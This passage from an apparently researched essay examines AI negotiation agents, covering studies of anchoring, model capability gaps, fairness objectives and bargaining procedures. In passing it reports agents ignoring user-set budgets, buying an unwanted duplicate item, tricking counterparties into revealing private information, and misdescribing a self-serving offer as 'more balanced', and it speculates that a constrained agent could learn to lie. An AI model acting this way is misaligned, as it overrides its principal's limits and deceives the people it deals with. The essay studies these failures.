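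These correlations are weaker evidence of anchoring than they look, because the positions of the opening and final prices both depend on the same cost and value. A seller might, for example, always open at 50 and settle at 45. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the opening price would be 75 per cent of the way from cost to value and the final price 62.5 per cent. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they would be at 25 and 12.5 per cent. The positions would rise and fall together although neither price had changed. The models did open at 50 very often, whatever the item had cost them. Because 50 is the midpoint between the average cost and the average value, a buyer who accepted it would have received half of the surplus on average. The study also had no games without an opening price for comparison.

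In simulations by Takenami and colleagues, both agents completed a satisfaction questionnaire after each negotiation. Anchored buyers paid much more but gave almost the same satisfaction scores as they did without anchoring. In a review of 50 pairs of negotiations, GPT-4o buyers reported more satisfaction with the anchored deal in 32, probably because they had talked the seller down from a higher number. Whatever such answers mean coming from a program, a principal who relied on her agent's own account would have had no warning that she had overpaid.

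### A marketplace run by Claude

People who delegate may not notice either. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

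Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants did not know that the models differed, or which market was real, until they had answered a survey.

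People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. In 44 cases, the same item sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. In an analysis of all 782 sales that compared each item only with itself, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each of these two differences is roughly an eighth of the average price, $20.05. In the most striking example, the same seller's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku.

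Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated cost of having a Haiku buyer, so most of it probably reflects differences in the goods sold. Even the estimates of $2.68 and $2.45 could be somewhat too high. Anthropic notes that the agents chose their own trading partners, so if Opus was better at finding promising ones, the figures overstate how well it haggled.

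The weaker agent's principal got worse prices, which moved money to the person on the other side, and made fewer deals, which benefited nobody. Neither loss shows that Opus exploited a bias. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku, selling the same ruby in another version of the sale, asked for $40 and came down to $35. Opus's higher asking price may have anchored the bidders, but it may also have been a better guess at what the ruby would fetch.

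The survey found little sign that people noticed. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw and ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

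With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to agree before chance became an unlikely explanation. The ranking therefore can't show that people were indifferent, only that any preference for Opus was not overwhelming. They also ranked whole collections of trades, and a person who got a book she really wanted through Haiku might reasonably put that ahead of a few dollars. Outside an experiment, she would not see what the better agent would have obtained.

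### Contracts that lose money

Anthropic recorded prices, but the surplus from selling a second-hand snowboard is hard to know. Liang and Xu avoided this problem by giving their agents a supply contract with exact payoffs. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, using a flagship, a mid-tier and an older or smaller "baseline" model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

A seller who makes a product for $30 a unit negotiates with a retailer who sells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T* within ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. Actual demand *D* varies around that average, and unsold stock is worthless, so the expected profits are

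buyer: 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*; seller: *T* − 30*q*,

where E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell.

A failed negotiation pays both sides nothing. The table shows the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Part of the largest possible joint surplus achieved | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
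| Average rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
| Contracts with an expected loss for one side | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% |

Two models without reasoning training accounted for nearly all of the bad contracts. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a bad contract in 36.2 per cent of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B did so in 20.0 per cent. The rate for the third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason, was 2.9 per cent. The two models without reasoning training were also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

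The usual mistake was paying more than the buyer could expect to earn. Suppose average demand is 40, with the spread that Liang and Xu used, and the buyer orders 40 units. It will sell about 36 on average, for about $2,160, because demand sometimes falls short and the unsold units go to waste. A buyer that overlooks the unsold units will expect $2,400 in revenue, so it might pay $2,300 and lose about $140 on average.

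A seller gains from this error, but the 19.2 per cent doesn't measure strong agents exploiting weak ones, because both sides were copies of the same model and the seller did not know which level of demand the buyer faced. Liang and Xu had instructed every agent to reject contracts that lost money, so an agent that accepted one either failed to follow the instruction or got the arithmetic wrong. A stronger seller might learn to provoke such mistakes, but the experiment did not test this because it did not pair baseline models with flagships.

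When GPT-5.2 negotiated with the smaller GPT-5-mini, it took 64.8 per cent of the surplus as the seller and 52.3 per cent as the buyer, an average of about 59 per cent. As a seller, it held out longer before agreeing than GPT-5-mini did, which looks more like hard bargaining than exploitation. The pairs created as much joint surplus as two copies of the same model, so an observer who tracked only efficiency would have missed the uneven split.

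### Equally capable models, unequal shares

If capability gaps fully explained lopsided deals, two copies of the same model should split the surplus evenly whenever their positions are equally strong. Positions in Liang and Xu's negotiations were slightly unbalanced, because the buyer lost more by waiting in half of them and the seller lost more in a quarter. But every model faced the same mix, so this imbalance cannot explain why the buyer's average share varied so widely between models.

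| Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

The average distance from an even split was 6 points for the baseline models, 9 for the mid-tier models and 19 for the flagships. Most of that increase comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the figures are not enough to conclude that deals become more lopsided as models improve. But the models did not move towards even splits as they improved.

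When the three flagships faced each other, Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 57 per cent of the surplus across both roles, GPT-5.2 took 49 and Qwen3-Max took 44. Gemini's lead over other companies' flagships was therefore almost as large as GPT-5.2's lead over a smaller model from its own company. Gemini typically opened by claiming between 82 and 92 per cent of the surplus, while Qwen, as a seller, tended to respond passively with its costs plus a margin. This pattern is consistent with Gemini anchoring Qwen, but also with Qwen asking for too little whoever it was dealing with. Qwen also kept only 34 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2, and only 9 per cent when it sold to a copy of itself.

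The differences between companies persisted when Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers. Charm and clever argument therefore cannot be the main cause, although an extreme number can still anchor the other agent.

Ríos and colleagues found that the split between two copies of the same model depended on the size of the surplus, which is the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, deals favoured the seller when the surplus was small and the buyer when it exceeded about 50 units. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change came at about 65 units. A person whose agent did well when the surplus was small could not safely assume that it would do equally well when the surplus was large.

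When one side was much less patient than the other, all nine of Liang and Xu's models split value more evenly than theory predicts. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side lost by waiting, and a perfectly rational party uses the other's impatience to demand more. When the buyer was much less patient, theory predicted a buyer's share of 13 per cent, but buyers got 40 per cent. When the seller was much less patient, theory predicted 91 per cent for the buyer, but buyers got 71 per cent. The models may have picked up a preference for fairness from human writing, or they may just have failed to use their advantage. If they failed to use it, a rational agent in their place would have taken more from the less patient party without exploiting any bias.

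### Instructions that make an agent warm or dominant

An agent's instructions can matter even when the model stays the same. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiation agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with all the others over a chair's price, a flat rental and a job offer, for over 120,000 negotiations in total. Liang and Xu put the count at 182,812 in a later version of the study.

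GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitiveness. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals in all the negotiations. When there were several issues to trade, they also created more value and earned more for themselves. But they earned less than colder agents in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents earned more in completed deals over several issues, but those deals had a lower total value.

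Averages over completed deals leave out the colder agents' impasses, so they can overstate how much value warm agents give up. The findings are also correlations between instructions and results, since nobody randomly added warmth to otherwise identical agents. People who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

The finding is odd from the principal's point of view. A human supplier who accepts a lower price from a pleasant customer may at least have enjoyed the conversation. But when an agent turns down a good offer because the other side was curt, its principal loses the deal even though she wasn't part of the conversation. An unbiased agent would consider tone only as evidence of whether the other side will keep its word.

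The agent that claimed the most value used a technical trick that made its counterparties reveal their private information. Of all the competition's results, this comes closest to the definition of exploitation, because the agent gained at the other side's expense and relied on a weakness that a sound negotiator would not have. Its counterparties rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with. The best all-round agent prepared for negotiations by listing its own goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities, as its instructions required. It ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and the impression it left.

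Instructions mattered less in Anthropic's marketplace. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but the asking prices they gave in their interviews were also about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. Buyers who asked for it paid no less. Both results can be true, because the MIT competitors tested and revised their instructions to win prizes, whereas a remark like "negotiate hard" in a short interview may change an agent's tone more than its decisions. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's characteristics and how they instruct their agents affect the outcomes.

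### Whether a stronger agent exploits a weaker one

In several studies, better models tended to get better terms, at least when the models came from the same company. Anthropic found this with real goods, and GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini when the two negotiated. In the games run by Ríos and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini earned little in either role. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about consumer purchases. Ríos and colleagues concluded that people relying on less capable models were at a systematic disadvantage. Some agents also ignored the budgets their users had set, and others failed to agree even though a deal would have benefited both sides.

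Ríos and colleagues describe these patterns as exploitation, and the word may fit in its everyday sense. But patience, better arithmetic or a more accurate idea of market prices could also explain a larger share. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same games. A Bayesian agent estimates what it doesn't know, such as what the other players want, and updates those estimates mathematically as it learns more. The Bayesian agents extracted the most surplus, using aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. An agent can evidently outdo its rivals by calculating carefully, without targeting their biases.

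The best evidence that capability gaps enable exploitation is the comparison between QwQ and Qwen2.5, in which the seller gained more from the weaker reasoner using the same tactic. But the seller was no stronger than the model it exploited, and the researchers had instructed it to open with a high price. No experiment here shows a stronger model identifying a weaker model's bias on its own and then exploiting it.

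There is less support for the view that more capable models divide value more evenly. Google's models stayed near an even split at every capability level, and all nine models in Liang and Xu's study split value more evenly than theory predicts, but Qwen3-Max gave its buyers 91 per cent. More capable models were consistently better at avoiding failed negotiations and loss-making contracts, and flagship models had neither when they bargained with themselves. A person represented by a flagship model could still get a poor share of the surplus, but would be unlikely to finish worse off than with no deal. All the models in these experiments now have more capable successors, so the rankings may already have changed.

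### Whether an agent protects its principal's biases from exploitation

An AI agent shields the person it represents from the other side's tactics. A supplier who never sees the $8 offer cannot be swayed by it, and one who leaves the talking to software will not concede out of tiredness. But this replaces the person's weaknesses with the agent's. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that different tactics work against AI agents and humans, and that AI agents can prepare more thoroughly than people but give up private information more easily. None of the experiments above had the same people bargain with and without an agent against the same counterparties, so we can't say which set of weaknesses leads to worse deals.

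The exchange would also be uneven if only some people could afford good agents. Giving everyone the same model would remove that difference. But when copies of the same model negotiate with each other, one role often gets the better deal, so all buyers might gain at the expense of all sellers.

Some human biases still affect the negotiation because the principal sets the agent's limits. Suppose a supplier who received $10 a case last year tells its agent to accept nothing less. The agent may reason perfectly and still turn down $9.50, because the supplier's loss framing is now part of its instructions. Two litigants who each overrate their case could likewise set limits that don't overlap, and their agents would reach an impasse however well they bargained. The interviews for *Project Deal* show that a person's number can directly affect the price, since sellers who named higher asking prices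 received more for what they sold. An agent might prevent the problem by asking where the number came from, much as Babcock and colleagues did by having litigants list the weaknesses of their case.

Nobody in Anthropic's marketplace could overrule an agent. This kept people from seeing the other side's numbers, but it also meant that one agent could buy its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. If people had to approve each deal, they could stop such a purchase, but they would also see the proposed price before deciding what the goods were worth to them, and that price could anchor them.

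## Designing agents and rules that do not exploit biases

Protecting a counterparty from exploitation means changing the agent's goals, what it may say, or the bargaining procedure. Asking principals to approve each deal would stop an agent from buying its principal a second snowboard, but it would not protect the counterparty. Much of the evidence on these changes is proofs and worked examples. The experiments mostly measure how agents divide value, so they seldom show whether a change reduced exploitation or only made the split more equal.

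### What the agent tries to achieve

As before, *A* is the surplus of the agent's principal and *C* is the counterparty's. An ordinary bargaining agent maximises *A*. The table shows three other objectives applied to the cups and the fruit basket. In the cups example, the retailer's agent faces a supplier prone to anchoring, and the unbiased benchmark is a price of $9.50. In the fruit basket example, the agent bargains for the woman, and the unbiased benchmark is the equal split.

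| Objective | Formula | What the agent must know | Price of the cups | Basket (hers, his) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the counterparty's surplus | maximise *A* + λ*C*, with λ between 0 and 1 | The counterparty's preferences and outside option, on the same scale as its principal's | The lowest the supplier will accept | $30, $15 |
| Maximise the Nash product | maximise *A* × *C* | The same, but each party can use its own scale | $9.50 | $30, $15 |
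| Cap the gain at the benchmark | maximise *A*, subject to *A* ≤ *A*₀ | *A*₀, the principal's surplus against an unbiased counterparty | $9.50 | $20, $20 |

Giving the counterparty's surplus a weight λ in the agent's score does little to prevent exploitation. Every dollar that a lower price moves from the supplier to the retailer adds 1 − λ to the score of the retailer's agent, so at any weight below 1 the agent still scores higher by getting a lower price. In the basket example, the third apple is worth $10 to the woman and $5 to the man, so her agent would take it even at a weight of 1. The weight does give the agent more reason to avoid impasses. In the earlier example, an agent that reached a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations by splitting the surplus evenly gained from demanding 60 per cent of the surplus as long as more than 75 per cent of negotiations still succeeded. With a weight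 of 0.5, more than 84 per cent must succeed.

An agent that maximises the Nash product gains nothing from anchoring in the cups negotiation, because (11 − *P*)(*P* − 8) is largest at $9.50 and a lower price would reduce its score. In the basket example, though, Nash's solution is the deal the woman obtained by lying, so this objective would not stop her agent from seeking that deal. The agent is also easy to deceive. If the supplier claims an outside option of $9 when the true figure is $8, the product appears largest at $10, and the retailer overpays by $0.50 a case.

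*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) mentions a fairness objective that penalises the squared difference between the two payoffs, −(*A* − *C*)². It would favour $20 each in the basket. On its own, however, it scores an impasse just as highly, because both payoffs are then zero. A designer would have to combine it with a reward for reaching a deal.

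The cap follows directly from the definition of exploitation, but it is the hardest to apply. The agent never negotiates with an unbiased version of the same supplier, so it has to estimate *A*₀ from tests or past negotiations. The cap also has a loophole, because *A*₀ depends on how the agent treats unbiased counterparties. If the agent invents a rival quote of $9, biased and unbiased suppliers both sell at $9, so the benchmark moves to $9 and the agent stays within its cap. An agent trained under a cap might therefore learn to tell lies that work on everyone instead of exploiting biases.

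### Honesty, correction and package offers

A rule against false statements about preferences, alternatives and limits closes that loophole by forbidding the invented quote and the fixed-pie lie. The agent can still decline to reveal the most its principal would pay, and may have good reason to. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues argue in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* that an agent should make the consequences of its actions clear to its user, but that being predictable to an opponent can be disastrous because the opponent can exploit that predictability.

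An honest agent can still exploit biases. An offer of $8 contains no false statement, and neither does silence about the oranges. Vague claims are also hard to police. In a transcript in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the model's own share from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent objected, and the two reached a more balanced deal. A less attentive counterparty might have accepted the description.

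A rule could require an agent to correct a counterparty who wrongly believes that the two sides' interests are opposed, rather than stay silent. If the woman's agent can see that the man thinks she likes oranges, it would have to tell him that she doesn't. He could then hold out for the equal split. This rule only works if the agent recognises the mistake, and an agent that profits from the mistake has a reason to overlook it. A simpler rule would require both sides to rank the issues before anyone makes an offer, whatever either side appears to believe.

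With a ranking, the man knows that she prefers apples but not by how much, so he could still settle for less than $20. Exact values would show him how much, but they would also show a self-interested agent on the other side how far it could push him.

Package offers can reveal a trade without either side disclosing its values. Suppose that waiting a month for delivery costs the retailer $0.20 a case. Its agent can offer $9.50 a case for delivery next week or $9.30 for delivery next month. Both options are equally good for the retailer. A supplier that saves $0.50 a case by delivering later will choose $9.30 and be $0.30 a case better off. It finds the trade even if it had assumed the retailer's interest in the date was opposed to its own.

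Packages can also combine separate negotiations. In an example from Baarslag and colleagues, the first and second parties can get payoffs of 1 and 6, or 3 and 2, in one negotiation. In the other, they can get 2 and 3, 4 and 2, or 6 and 1. Each negotiation is a pure conflict if they settle it on its own. If the first party gets its way in the first negotiation and the second party in the second, each ends with 5 in total. If they do the reverse, each ends with 7.

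A choice of packages doesn't prevent anchoring. The retailer's agent could offer packages at $8 and $7.80 instead, and the supplier would still pick the more efficient one, but the low offers would pull down the price it accepted. The agent could also learn about the supplier's costs from its choice and use that information in the next negotiation. Offering several packages therefore protects the joint surplus better than it protects the supplier's share.

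### Sealed offers, cooling off and second settlements

Changing the negotiation procedure can help even when nobody controls the other side's agent. If both sides submit sealed offers simultaneously and settle at the midpoint, as in Babcock and colleagues' mock lawsuit, neither side's first number can anchor the other. Last year's price or a published list price can still act as an anchor.

Sealed offers also do not stop agents from asking for too much. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all copies of the same model, each submitted one sealed price. When the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6 per cent of the available gains and Grok 4.7 captured 97.4 per cent. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, the shares fell to 64.1 and 62.1 per cent. Sellers asked for more above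 their costs and buyers offered less, so worthwhile trades failed. Erdogan and colleagues did not test open first offers, so their results do not show how much anchoring sealed offers prevent.

Allowing more messages can narrow the advantage of going first. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game, a buyer and a seller, again copies of one model, negotiate one price. When the first mover could make one offer and the other could only accept or refuse, GPT-5.1 sellers given both sides' valuations took 97.3 per cent of the surplus when they went first and 0.4 per cent when they went second. With six messages, they took 74.5 per cent going first and 32.6 per cent going second. The first mover's advantage comes mostly from bargaining power, since a party that can't make a counteroffer gains nothing by refusing a small profit. Even with six messages, GPT-5.1 often waited until its last chance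 to make an offer, and in about three quarters of those cases it demanded more than it had before.

A cooling-off period gives people time to reconsider after they have signed. A supplier that had agreed to $8.90 could check other prices and think about what the retailer would pay elsewhere. Thinking about the other side's position reduced anchoring in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, though those participants did so during the negotiation. The man who accepted three oranges would gain nothing from the extra time, because he believes the split is equal. A supplier could also abuse the period by signing and then using the deal to get a better offer elsewhere.

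Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, proposed that parties could also use the time after signing to improve their deal. In his "post-settlement settlement", they ask a third party to look for a deal they both prefer, and either can refuse it and keep the signed one. If the man and woman had cut the basket in half, worth $15 to each, a third party who learned their tastes could propose the equal honest split, worth $20 to each, and both would accept.

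The same safeguard also protects an exploitative deal. Once the woman has all the apples and the man all the oranges, no change can benefit him without making her worse off, so she would veto any proposal to return an apple. Raiffa's procedure can recover value that both sides overlooked, but not value that one side took from the other. It cannot improve a deal negotiated over price alone.

### Adjusted Winner

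A mediator could instead compute the settlement before anyone makes an offer. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* describes an AI "black box" that would receive both sides' preferences and limits without revealing them to either. Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, had already designed a formula that such a mediator could use, called Adjusted Winner. It has three steps:

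1. Each party secretly divides 100 points among the items.
2. Each item goes to the party that gave it more points.
3. The party with the higher total hands over items, or parts of them, until the totals are equal. It starts with the item for which the ratio of its own points to the other party's is lowest.

If both parties report their priorities honestly, the Adjusted Winner procedure produces a Pareto efficient division that gives them equal points and leaves neither preferring the other's items. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that no other procedure that splits at most one item is both efficient and guaranteed to give the parties equal points. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* applies the method to priorities that Raiffa published for the Panama Canal treaty talks. The United States and Panama would each have received 66 of their 100 points across the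 ten disputed issues.

In the fruit basket, the woman gives 100 points to the apples and none to the oranges, and the man gives 50 to each. She gets the apples and he gets the oranges, so she leads by 100 to 50. She must then hand over a fraction *p* of the apples such that

100(1 − *p*) = 50 + 50*p*.

The solution is *p* = 1/3, or one apple, which leaves each with 66.7 points. Both value the whole basket at $30, so 66.7 points are worth $20 to each.

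If she knows his points, she can report 51 for apples and 49 for oranges. She still wins the apples and he still wins the oranges, but she seems to lead by only 51 to 50. The equation becomes 51(1 − *p*) = 50 + 50*p*, so she hands over 1/101 of the apples. She keeps $29.70 worth and he gets $15.15, so a fair procedure does not prevent this kind of lying.

Adjusted Winner does change why the lie works. Without the procedure, the lie works partly by exploiting the man's fixed-pie bias, his belief that his interests and the woman's are opposed. Under Adjusted Winner, it works only by deception, because he submits his points without hearing from her. An honest man without the bias would lose just as much.

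NYU responds that manipulation requires precise knowledge of the other side's points, which people rarely have. The table shows what happens when the manipulator's information is slightly wrong.

| Her report (apples, oranges) | His report | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 (honest) | 50, 50 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 60, 40 | 50, 50 | $27.27 | $16.36 |
| 51, 49 | 50, 50 | $29.70 | $15.15 |
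| 51, 49 | 52, 48 | $0.87 | $15.15 |

If he values apples at 52 points, her report of 51 leaves her with the oranges and a small share of the apples. But a more cautious lie, such as a report of 60, would still earn her $27.27 and leave room for an error of several points in her estimate. An AI agent with a supplier's past contracts might estimate the points well enough for that, so the reply is less reassuring for software than for a couple dividing their furniture.

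Lying is riskier when both sides try it. In another of NYU's examples, Carol values a Matisse at 75 points and a Picasso at 25, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If both report honestly, each gets 75 points. If Carol alone knows the other's tastes, she can report 26 for the Matisse and 74 for the Picasso, and finish with about 83 points. But if both misreport in this way, each gets the painting they value at only 25 points.

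*Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Salame, concludes that honesty is not always the best policy but is the only safe one. Honest reporting guarantees a party at least half of the total by its own valuation, which is $15 for the man. He also gets roughly that amount when the other party is a well-informed liar. Aziz and colleagues proved that the procedure has a near-equilibrium in which one party reports honestly, the other reports almost the same points, and neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report. The second party's report is the fixed-pie lie, except for the small difference that decides who gets what.

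### What no procedure can guarantee

One might hope to find a better formula that made honesty pay. For trade in a single object, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a perfect one does not exist. They considered one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows their own valuation but not the other's. The valuations are independent, and it is uncertain beforehand whether the buyer values the object more. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

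- each party does best by being honest if the other is;
- neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider pays a subsidy;
- the parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more.

In the cups example, the retailer has a reason to understate what it would pay, because its report affects the price. A mediator could remove that reason by charging the retailer $8, the lowest valuation at which it would still have traded with this supplier. To keep the supplier honest too, the mediator would have to pay it $11. Somebody must then contribute the missing $3 a case, which is the whole joint surplus. The theorem implies that no scheme can avoid a shortfall without giving up one of the other conditions.

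Without a subsidy, sealed offers can miss trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere between $8 and $12. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both sides shade their offers in their own favour, so they trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $1 higher than the seller's. They capture about 84 per cent of the possible gains, and no unsubsidised procedure does better in this case.

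Even perfectly rational parties with private information will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both. A few impasses therefore do not show that an agent or a procedure is badly designed, and the benchmark for unbiased negotiation has to include them.

A rule-maker could also replace haggling with a fixed price that each side accepts or refuses. Neither side can then gain by lying or make an extreme opening offer. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's valuation, a suitable fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains. Losing half would be a large sacrifice, but it may be acceptable where exploitation is common and bargaining creates little value.

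Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility result relies on an assumption about how people value money. If the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations enough, efficient trade can be possible even though each has private information.

### Who should receive which information

If agents need some information to find good trades but use additional information to demand better terms, a designer can control what they learn. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models. In their main trading game, two copies of a model held different amounts of two goods and could exchange up to eight messages. The researchers told each agent its own values for the goods and, in some games, also the other side's ranking of the goods or its exact values.

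In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one and captured half of the possible gains. When they also knew each other's rankings, they swapped two for two and captured all of the gains. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent obtained two units for one, increasing its own gain but reducing the total to 75 per cent of what was possible. Averages over 90 markets varied more between models.

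| Model on both sides | Gains captured with rankings | Gains captured with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that already traded well with rankings did worse with exact values, while the other two did better. In some markets, the agent that moved second had more room to increase its gain at the first agent's expense. With GPT-6 Sol in these markets, exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and lowered the first agent's by 22.5.

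Exact information can also make the agreement rate misleading. In the single-price game with four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93.3 per cent, but the agents divided the surplus less evenly. Erdogan and colleagues measured evenness using a version of the Nash product that scores an equal split as 1, and the average score among completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. For a single deal, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a split of 70 to 30, and a score of 0.24 to a split of about 94 to 6.

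These results support giving negotiators rankings when the trade is simple. With ten goods, good exchanges were harder to find, so exact values helped nine of the ten models capture more. GPT-6 Sol's results barely changed.

Another option is to give the exact values only to a mediator. In a further test with four models, a third copy of the model proposed a trade that would maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or refused. The results were close to the maximum when the mediator knew the exact values, but worse than direct negotiation when it had only rankings or less. Mediation changed the objective and how the agents communicated, as well as who held the information, so the improvement can't be attributed to secrecy alone.

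The mediator in the experiments had correct values. A mediator in a real negotiation has to ask for them, and could receive answers like the 51 and 49 points in the basket. The experiments also had no agents known to lack a particular bias. The lopsided deals could have come from firm bargaining with better information, so they are evidence of unequal splits rather than exploitation.

### Rules about which agents may bargain

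Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, when people choose their agents. They start with a hypothetical contract negotiation in which each party chooses either an expensive or a cheap model. One party also decides whether to add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes bargaining more efficient but strengthens that party's position.

Each party does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second party also does best with the tool. These choices leave them with 3.90 each, which is worse for both than the 3.91 and 4.23 they would have had if both had used expensive models without the tool.

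If a platform banned the tool, the total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, split 4.62 and 3.85, but the party that lost its tool would be slightly worse off. People may therefore oppose a rule that restrains them even if it raises joint surplus.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then used average results from bargaining games among 13 real models. When both parties could choose any model, the only stable pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a total payoff of 0.073. Restricting both parties to Google's Gemini models raised the total by about 11 per cent, but only if the platform also excluded an outdated version. Allowing that version created another stable outcome, which was worse than having no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for parties that followed the recommendation, raised the total by about 30 per cent. The vouchers cost about a tenth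 of the original total.

The study did not test these rules on any platform. It calculated the gains from a payoff table for models that newer ones have since replaced, and it measured them in total payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could aim for fairness or the Nash product instead, but a table of average payoffs between models cannot show which deals came from exploiting a bias.

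### Why anyone would choose a restrained agent

The largest obstacle may be the principal, who can lose money by choosing a restrained agent. A retailer that does so pays $9.50 for a case of cups that rivals with unrestrained agents get for $8.90. INSEAD Knowledge warns that some designers may build agents to exploit cooperative ones, and that powerful clients may impose their preferred agents on smaller counterparts. Baarslag and colleagues expect that people may say negotiation agents should be ethical, then abandon the principle if it costs them money.

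Repeat business gives the retailer one reason for restraint. Suppose profit in the next round of trading is worth 90 per cent as much as profit now, and the retailer earns nothing once the supplier leaves. Restraint earns $1.50 a case each round, which is worth $15 over the whole relationship. Exploitation earns $2.10 a round, but drives the supplier away with probability *q* after each one. It is worth

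2.10 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *q*)).

Restraint is worth more if *q* exceeds about 4.4 per cent, so even a small risk of losing the supplier can outweigh the extra $0.60.

In *Brave new procurement deals*, suppliers were more willing to deal again with the collaborative chatbot, which is some evidence that counterparties react this way. But people can only punish what they notice, and deals did not seem less fair to them after the fixed-pie lie, or when a weaker agent got them worse prices in Anthropic's marketplace. If suppliers do not realise that an anchor moved their price, *q* may be close to zero. Repeat business therefore discourages offensive behaviour more reliably than it discourages exploitation.

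A reputation system could spread information beyond the person who was harmed. Baarslag and colleagues note that such systems encourage cooperation in simpler games, but say that repeated automated negotiation needs more research. Unlike most conversations between people, negotiations between software agents leave records, which an auditor could compare across many suppliers.

Platform rules avoid the problem of rivals if everyone on the platform must follow them. The Technion calculations show that such rules could raise total payoffs, but they aren't evidence that a working marketplace would adopt them. To enforce the rules, a platform has to control the models or tools that people use. It also has its own interests. A platform that earns a fee on each sale will favour rules that increase the number of deals, including deals that one side would regret. If large buyers bring in most of its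 revenue, it may hesitate to restrain their agents because those buyers can threaten to leave.

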